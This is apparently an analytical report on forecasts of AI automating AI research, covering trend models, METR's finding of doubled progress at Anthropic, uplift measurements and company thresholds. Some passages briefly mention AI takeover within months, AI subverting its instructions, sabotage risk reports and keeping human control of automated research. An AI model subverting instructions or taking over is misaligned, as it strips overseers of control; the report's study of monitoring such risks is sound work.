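In the first equation, L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is computing power, and R is research output. When AI can do 75% of tasks, all the researchers work on the remaining quarter, so each of those tasks gets four times as much human labour. The second equation converts research output into software efficiency, S, and β controls how much harder each further gain becomes. The third equation calculates f from effective compute, C × S, using the same kind of S-curve that METR fits to time horizons. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks.

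Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. In the model, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, depending on v, which sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

A rough calculation with values near the middle of these ranges puts 99% automation in September 2031. Going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), and at that rate the increase takes about 5.7 years. The full simulation, which includes AI speeding up research, ideas getting harder to find and chip purchases slowing after 2029, gives a median of 2032.

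The feedback in this model is fairly weak, because Kwa assumes research depends much more on computing power than on labour. With α at about 0.2, near the middle of the range, quadrupling labour raises research output by only a third.

Kwa's model differs from the AI Futures Model in three conservative assumptions. First, it rules out superexponential growth. Second, automation approaches 100% without ever reaching it, whereas the AI Futures Project's curve for coding levels off at 105% and so passes full automation at a definite level of capability. Third, plentiful AI work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce human work on the others, while the AI Futures Model allows this to a small degree. Kwa also leaves out research taste, which drives a second acceleration in the AI Futures Model after coding is automated. Kwa's model is less conservative in one respect, since unlimited computing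 power could produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff.

Kwa's model still reaches 99% automation in 2032. A high β and a slow conversion of capability into automation delay that date the most, and Kwa found that both would have to be unfavourable to push it past 2036. Kwa spent about 15 hours building the model and writing it up. Its parameters are mostly educated guesses, and it can't be tested against past data because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model is useful because it shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the AI Futures Project's boldest assumptions.

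### Moving the date later, then earlier

The record of revisions is the closest thing to a test of these methods. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own research during 2027. The group chose that year because they considered it the most likely single year. Their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates, which puts the median after the most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and other members had medians as late as the early 2030s.

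The first version of the AI Futures Model, in December 2025, put the median for full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April 2026, the medians for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the change came from new measurements, including a revised version of METR's trend and the results of three new models. The rest came from judgement, such as the choice of a shorter required horizon. In the simple time-horizon calculation, reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and the required horizon from three years to one shortens the wait from 60 months to 37. By August, Kokotajlo's median had moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030.

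The group also compared events with its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that coding uplift, the item closest to automated research, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the average depended more on benchmark scores and data centres. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, but it is weak evidence about research. Lifland and colleagues later explained part of the uplift gap by saying that the scenario's starting estimate of how much AI was helping had been too high.

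Older trend models contained a similar error. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who each built one, predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power quite well. But Scott Alexander, in a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, notes that algorithms improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% they had assumed. Cotra had taken the lower figure mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task. One year at 200% brings about as much progress as four years at 30%, so an error in this one input can put a forecast years out even if the model's structure and several other inputs are good.

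### The surprise of November 2026

In early November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. The acceleration also came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario, although events had previously been running behind that scenario.

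The group's forecasters all moved the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call TED-AI, would arrive before 2028. They reached these dates by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
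|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much work AI does by itself | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| A simple feedback model by Davidson | 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

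In the last method, the forecasters keep only the simulated futures in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and read the dates off those. In most of these runs, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher, so it has little further to go. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates became later, because the runs that met both conditions were growing more slowly. Since the dates come from a small part of the model's range, they depend heavily on whether the model is accurate there.

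The methods also aren't independent. Most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate based on it, so an error in either would move several of the dates at once.

An outcome with a probability under 4% should reduce confidence in a model, but by how much depends on the alternatives. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the August model and gave the other 10% to a faster one that put the chance of such an acceleration at 40%. After seeing it, the probability of the August model being right falls to 47%:

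(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.47

This calculation assumes the acceleration was 1.7. With a total of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, it attributes a factor of only about 1.2 to AI. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no strong conclusion. They published the new dates quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they called for a pause or substantial slowdown in AI development.

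### How other forecasters reacted

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not all as far. Cotra considered METR's findings the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years and wrote that they pointed, "naively", to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz also thought many people were catching up on evidence they should have taken seriously months before.

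The same post covers two revised forecasts about other milestones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separated two claims that people were conflating. Davidson updated strongly on the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately on the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, which Davidson thought "could go either way".

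Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings but reached the opposite conclusion in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. One objection is that evidence about speed at AI research is not evidence about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field, which may need data from outside AI. This is a good objection to the 35% to 65% for TED-AI, but it does not affect the 2027 date for automated research, which is what most company thresholds concern.

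### What the loop needs to sustain itself

Automation leads to runaway progress only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Kwa didn't design METR's model to answer whether this will happen, but its symbols help show what people disagree about.

Suppose that AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. If software efficiency S doubles, AI labour doubles too, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. It may grow by more than that if the AI is also smarter, so let labour grow as S^k, with k equal to 1 when the only gain is more copies. Research output then grows as S^(k × α), while the difficulty of further progress grows as S^β. The growth rate of S is proportional to S^(k × α − β), so progress accelerates when

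r = (k × α) / β > 1

At the midpoints of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and β is 0.65. With k at 1, r is about 0.33, and the feedback loop fades out. If computing power for experiments could grow in step with labour, the exponent on research inputs would be α + ζ, or about 0.9, and r would be 1.4, within the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. Progress in the same research field can therefore look explosive or sluggish, depending on whether extra labour can substitute for extra experiments.

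Davidson's analysis breaks the loop into the same three quantities. The first is how much labour a given gain in capability brings. The evidence on this became much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability at Anthropic had brought a large rise in useful labour. With the other values at METR's midpoints, k would have to exceed 3. The second is whether labour helps without more computing power. Davidson takes the doubling as evidence against economists who expect computing power to limit progress almost immediately. A limit could still appear later, especially if the benefits of some algorithms only appear in very large training runs. The third quantity, how much capability a given amount of research buys, looked only slightly better than before.

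Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without a runaway loop. Automated research would then cross a threshold set at a doubling of the pace of progress with or without such a loop, although the time left to respond would be very different.

### Is it labour or experiments?

Cotra works backwards from the doubling to the labour needed. If training compute stays on trend, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as usual for overall progress to double. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute also stays on trend, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported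 in an informal poll.

If uplift keeps growing with capability, it compounds, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But this assumes that experiment compute is on trend, and Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly isn't. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because each chip is then worth more. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute from its trend level would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, without any help from AI labour.

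Tadepalli also finds the uplift figures hard to believe. Under the same model, a sevenfold uplift would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. In OpenAI's survey of its own staff, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep the newest models. Those answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which by itself would speed up progress by only 10% to 12%.

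Multiplying that by 1.24 gives a total of about 1.4, which is just within METR's range and well below its central estimate. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed. The 1.3 also comes from a different company. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

Google DeepMind's recovery is hard to explain if AI labour is already deciding the race, because a company that fell behind should then have stayed behind. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have caught up with competitors on public benchmarks, even though its internal models were supposed to be weaker. Tadepalli concedes that it may still be behind on unreleased models.

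The forecast depends on whether an acceleration comes from extra chips or from AI labour. Extra chips can sustain it only as long as the company keeps buying them faster than before, while AI labour can help build better AI, which then speeds up research further. Anthropic's acceleration threshold reflects this distinction by requiring a plausible link to automation.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

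In September 2026, the technologist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Keeping up today's pace already takes exponentially more money, chips and people every year, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, and admits he may be the next forecaster to underestimate it.

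If AI labour grows only in proportion to efficiency, METR's midpoint estimates imply a feedback loop about three times too weak to sustain itself, which is closer to Naam's view than to the AI Futures Project's. But Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, six weeks before METR reported a doubling at Anthropic. That report counts against his claim, but it does not refute the estimate of the loop's strength, because a loop that later fades can still cause a one-time jump in speed. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, although much of the evidence is secret.

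Naam (2026) replied in November with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's trend using capability scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either the extended trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

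Critics answered that the capability index may be a poor way to extend METR's trend, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks in the data may be impossible. Impossible tasks matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the jobs staff give an AI can't be done by anyone, for instance because a file is missing, the AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured horizon would be very short even if it could handle much longer tasks that were possible. METR's tasks don't have this problem, since people have completed them.

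This could explain a large part of the gap in levels. It explains the slow growth less well, unless staff also handed over harder work as the models improved, as people tend to do with better tools. Naam argues that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company is simply ahead, because it hasn't published data on real work as detailed as OpenAI's.

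## How much does AI speed up AI research, and how well can it be measured?

Trend models need a figure for how much AI helps researchers today, and estimates of labour uplift run from about 1.2 to 12. The estimates differ partly because uplift itself varies, since people at different organisations use different models for different work, and partly because every way of measuring it has its own bias. Controlled trials now tend to underestimate uplift, while staff surveys and counts of code tend to overestimate it. Labour uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2 by the middle of 2026. How much that speeds up AI progress depends on how heavily research relies on computing power, which nobody has measured well.

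### Controlled trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign whether people can use AI on each task. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed planned tasks from their own projects before METR made the assignments, then recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

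METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, and the new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these results, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

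Selection of this kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 10% on half of their tasks and by 60% on the other half. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer holds back every task in the second half, the trial measures 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, gives a 6% speedup overall and about 20% under assumptions that deliberately favour AI. However, work that nobody will do without AI is hard to correct for, because METR's trial contains so little of it.

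METR has suggested shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Having each developer work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment even harder. Both trials also studied open-source programming, which is only part of what AI researchers do.

METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. These figures are best read as upper bounds on the speedup, because people use an agent where it helps most and for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

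### What staff report

Anthropic's employees have reported steeply rising gains from AI. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% productivity boost, according to the publisher O'Reilly. In February 2026, a small group of researchers gave a median productivity estimate of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, 130 research staff gave a median of 4 times for Mythos Preview, and by autumn an informal poll gave about 12 times. The groups and questions changed between surveys, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

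Respondents to the March poll estimated how much more they produced than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. That wording should exclude work they did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still thinks the true figure was somewhat lower than 4.

The meaning of "4 times" is also unclear. Redwood Research considers the most straightforward reading to be that Anthropic would be just as happy without its AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. Someone who answers 4 because a typical coding task now takes a quarter of the time is making a much weaker claim. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put the true labour uplift at about 1.6.

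METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiplier of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's first trial measured a slowdown during the period the 1.3 estimate covers, though among different people. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

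OpenAI asked 101 people how much headcount they would trade for its agents. This question is probably better worded, because people can judge a loss of colleagues more easily than they can imagine a year without AI, but the answers are still hypothetical.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated what it implies for research, starting from the assumption that AI helps with nothing except coding. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for combining inputs, the uplift is

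U = M^β

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is 2.83.

Extra code might be worth little to someone who has no time to think about the results. Kwa therefore tried a more general model in which code can replace other research work easily or hardly at all:

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speedup that gives 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
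|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| As in Cobb-Douglas | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding far faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. The cancellation is almost exact when code output grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

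The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. Kwa set β at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable. The uplift is 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI.

There are three other reasons to lower the estimate:

- AI may write more lines for the same result. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4, and Kwa's uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. (That range also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.)
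- Much of the new code may be barely useful. METR's staff have used AI to redo a project's entire statistics for a single sanity check. Redwood Research made a similar point when it guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.
- Researchers may be writing more code than their work needs because coding with AI is fun.

The estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2 if AI also makes the rest of the job 1.3 times faster. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some METR colleagues disagree.

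Another reason for caution is that much of the newest code at OpenAI may not be leading to more experiments. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), an anonymous reader's notes on the company's November charts, reports that code per contributor has risen about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. In September, OpenAI had reported a record number of experiments per person for August, but cautioned that its computing power had also grown. If the notes are right, the reason could be a shortage of chips to run more experiments.

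### Tests of research tasks

AI models now score near the maximum on many tests of research engineering. On SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, their scores rose from low single digits to near-perfect in two years. The LessWrong user wunan quotes comments on an Anthropic system card in which all of the company's AI research evaluations were close to saturation. A saturated test doesn't show that the work itself has been automated. METR's *Notes* include a study of a version of SWE-bench in which the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests.

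One way to avoid saturation is to use a test with no top score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This test can still distinguish between strong models, but it covers one narrow skill, and the model gets exact feedback after every attempt.

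Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly and used another copy of Claude as the judge, the rise between models is more informative than the 64% itself.

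In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. On METR's newer tasks, which require more judgement, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported.

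### OpenAI's record of delegated work

Companies can also measure how often AI succeeds at the tasks staff actually give it. OpenAI published such data on November 18, 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

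The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which serves finished models.

Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If the clearly specified share rises from 26% to 72%, overall success doubles from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the models. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gain. OpenAI could separate the effect of task choice from that of better models by giving old and new models the same sample of past tasks.

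A success rate also isn't an uplift. Imagine a three-hour task for which writing the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour, and suppose the researcher does the whole job by hand whenever the agent fails:

| Agent's success rate | Average time per task | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

In this example, the first doubling of the success rate saves less time than the rise from 46% to 79%, because failures take up the most researcher time. A real failure may take up less time than one in this example if the agent leaves something useful behind, or more if it leaves a mistake that nobody notices.

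OpenAI also tracks how long agents run, which averages 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. This measures activity, so an agent that spends all night on a useless experiment still raises the average. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

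Anthropic's 26% for August can't be compared with any of these, because it is a share of the company's research and development work, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks its staff chose to delegate.

### Capability indices

An index of model capabilities measures what all this research produces. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks. The statistical method resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. For a similar index of mathematics, Epoch AI models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

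P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Models that took some of the same tests link the others together on one scale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added more data and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well but forecasts badly.

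Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines predicted progress best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate.

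WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests companies haven't trained for these conditions, though Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, so research without clear right answers may not have sped up as much.

The acceleration began in 2024, when AI was doing very little of the research, so capabilities can accelerate without much help from AI labour. An index doesn't show whether the cause was a new training method, more chips or automated research.

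Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models are compared. In spring 2026, Todd noted that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the index, but that an outside estimate of its score on Epoch AI's version put it on trend. A commenter pointed out that both figures came from Anthropic's data, which the outside estimate had converted to include OpenAI's and Google's models. A company that is catching up with competitors can appear to be accelerating if it is compared only with its own earlier models. Todd also thought an unusually large training run might explain the jump. METR later estimated a doubling at Anthropic, based partly on the internal index.

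### From a doubling back to labour

Cotra's guess that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers a tenfold uplift rests on three steps, each with its own assumption.

The first step is from overall progress to algorithms. If training compute stays on its usual trend, better algorithms must supply all of the extra growth in effective compute, so they have to improve x times as fast as usual, where

x = 2 + c/s

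and c and s are the normal growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency (on a logarithmic scale). If the two normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, x is 3. If algorithms normally contribute twice as much, x is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. If the company had also increased its training compute faster than usual, algorithms would have had less to make up.

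The second step is from algorithms to labour and experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model,

x = L^w × E^(1 − w)

where L is labour uplift, E is experiment compute relative to its trend, and w is the weight of labour. Cotra assumes that w is one half and E is 1, so L is x squared, or 4 to 9. L here means faster researchers rather than more of them. A tenfold uplift is as if each person got ten days of work done for every day that passed outside, which Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved by hiring.

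Nobody knows w, and it matters a great deal:

| Weight of labour | Uplift needed if x is 2 | If x is 2.5 | If x is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 (experiments matter more) | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Kwa cites the 3.5 in the top row as the uplift at which research and development would run twice as fast. But Anthropic's threshold requires overall capabilities to improve twice as fast. If training compute stays on trend, x must be 2.5 to 3 to meet that threshold, and the same formula then gives an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4.

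If experiments matter more than Cotra assumes, AI labour alone is much less likely to explain a doubling, because researchers would need an uplift of 21 or more. Extra chips become a much better explanation. If x is 2.5, raising experiment compute to twice its trend lowers the required uplift from 6.3 to 3.1 when w is 0.5, and from 21 to about 4 when w is 0.3. Explaining an acceleration therefore requires knowing how much computing power went into experiments, as well as how productive the staff felt.

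The third step accounts for the extra labour needed to maintain the faster pace as easy ideas run out sooner. METR's eight-parameter trend model provides an estimate. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year but now improves 2.5 times as fast. After three months, it is 1.5 times what it would have been at the normal pace. At the model's midpoint for how quickly ideas get harder, the uplift needed to maintain the faster pace has by then risen from 6.3 to about 11, and it reaches about 18 after six months. Cotra considers values substantially above or below 10 plausible.

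The same formulas can estimate overall progress from labour uplift. The figures below assume that training compute and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress and that all computing power stays on trend. They leave out the third step, so they are somewhat too high for an acceleration that has lasted several months.

| Labour uplift | Overall progress if w is 0.5 | If w is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
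| 1.6 (Greenblatt, spring 2026) | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa, July) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff, March) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 (informal poll, autumn) | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |

Only the informal poll implies that AI had doubled the pace of research, and only with the higher weight on labour. Even the median answer of 4 from Anthropic's staff is therefore consistent with the company's statement in spring that AI had not doubled its pace. If AI labour has now doubled the pace, either uplift has risen very quickly since spring or the earlier estimates were too low.

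### Which indicators give warning

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures together, which would give better data. It describes two of them as leading indicators: tests of AI on research tasks, and trials that compare people and AI. The table classifies the other measures by when each number can change.

| Indicator | Timing | Reason |
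|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Leads | A model has an ability before staff rely on it |
| Trials comparing people and AI | Leads, if quick enough | Each trial takes months, and models change meanwhile |
| AI's permissions and its use in high-stakes decisions | Leads full automation | Companies hand over some decisions before the whole job |
| Staff surveys | Moves with automation | People report what they already do |
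| How researchers spend their time | Moves with automation | People shift from writing code to checking it |
| How a company divides its computing power | Moves with automation or lags | AI researchers need chips once they are useful |
| Number of researchers, and spending on computing power relative to staff | Lags | Hiring and budgets change slowly |
| Cases of AI subverting its instructions, and reviews of errors that people missed | Lags | Something has to go wrong first |

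Some lagging indicators are still worth collecting because the proposal also covers whether people can keep control of the research. For example, Chan and colleagues would be worried if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work. They also want companies to record whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which a single uplift figure would not show.

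They suggest that companies start with evaluations and staff surveys, which are relatively easy. They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their computing power. Outside groups can begin with public estimates of computing power and the number of researchers, but neither gives much warning.

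## What happened when a company came close to its threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its best model was below the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Nine months later, it declared that it had met the upper one. METR examined the evidence several times during this period, which makes this the best-documented test of such a threshold so far. The measurements were never precise enough to show whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, and outsiders saw much less of the evidence than the company did.

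### February: Claude Opus 4.6 stays below the line

On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, full automation of entry-level research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did much of this work anyway, because it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The exact verdict therefore mattered less than it would have if Anthropic had waited for a conclusive test before taking precautions.

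The assessments were subjective because models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The February risk report, the company's first, relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

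### May: METR finds the evidence inadequate

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, and most of METR's objections were about the survey.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have picked the same option, so even 16 identical answers wouldn't show that the chance was low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

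Five of the 16 gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone. Still, following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey, because people who underestimated the model don't get the same chance to reconsider. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a "no".

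The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the threshold, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work. In METR's 2025 trial, though, developers had overestimated how much AI helped them, so it isn't obvious in which direction the survey was wrong.

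METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had treated the automation of research as all or nothing. Progress could become much faster without full automation if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction. By November, Anthropic was in a milder version of this position. The pace of progress had roughly doubled, but Anthropic had no model that could replace its research staff.

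METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. That record of use is reassuring, but a company doesn't have it on the day a model comes out, when it has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

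Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of this review. It didn't, and it made no redactions.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was its second. It was published on August 14 and covered a period ending July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to ship.

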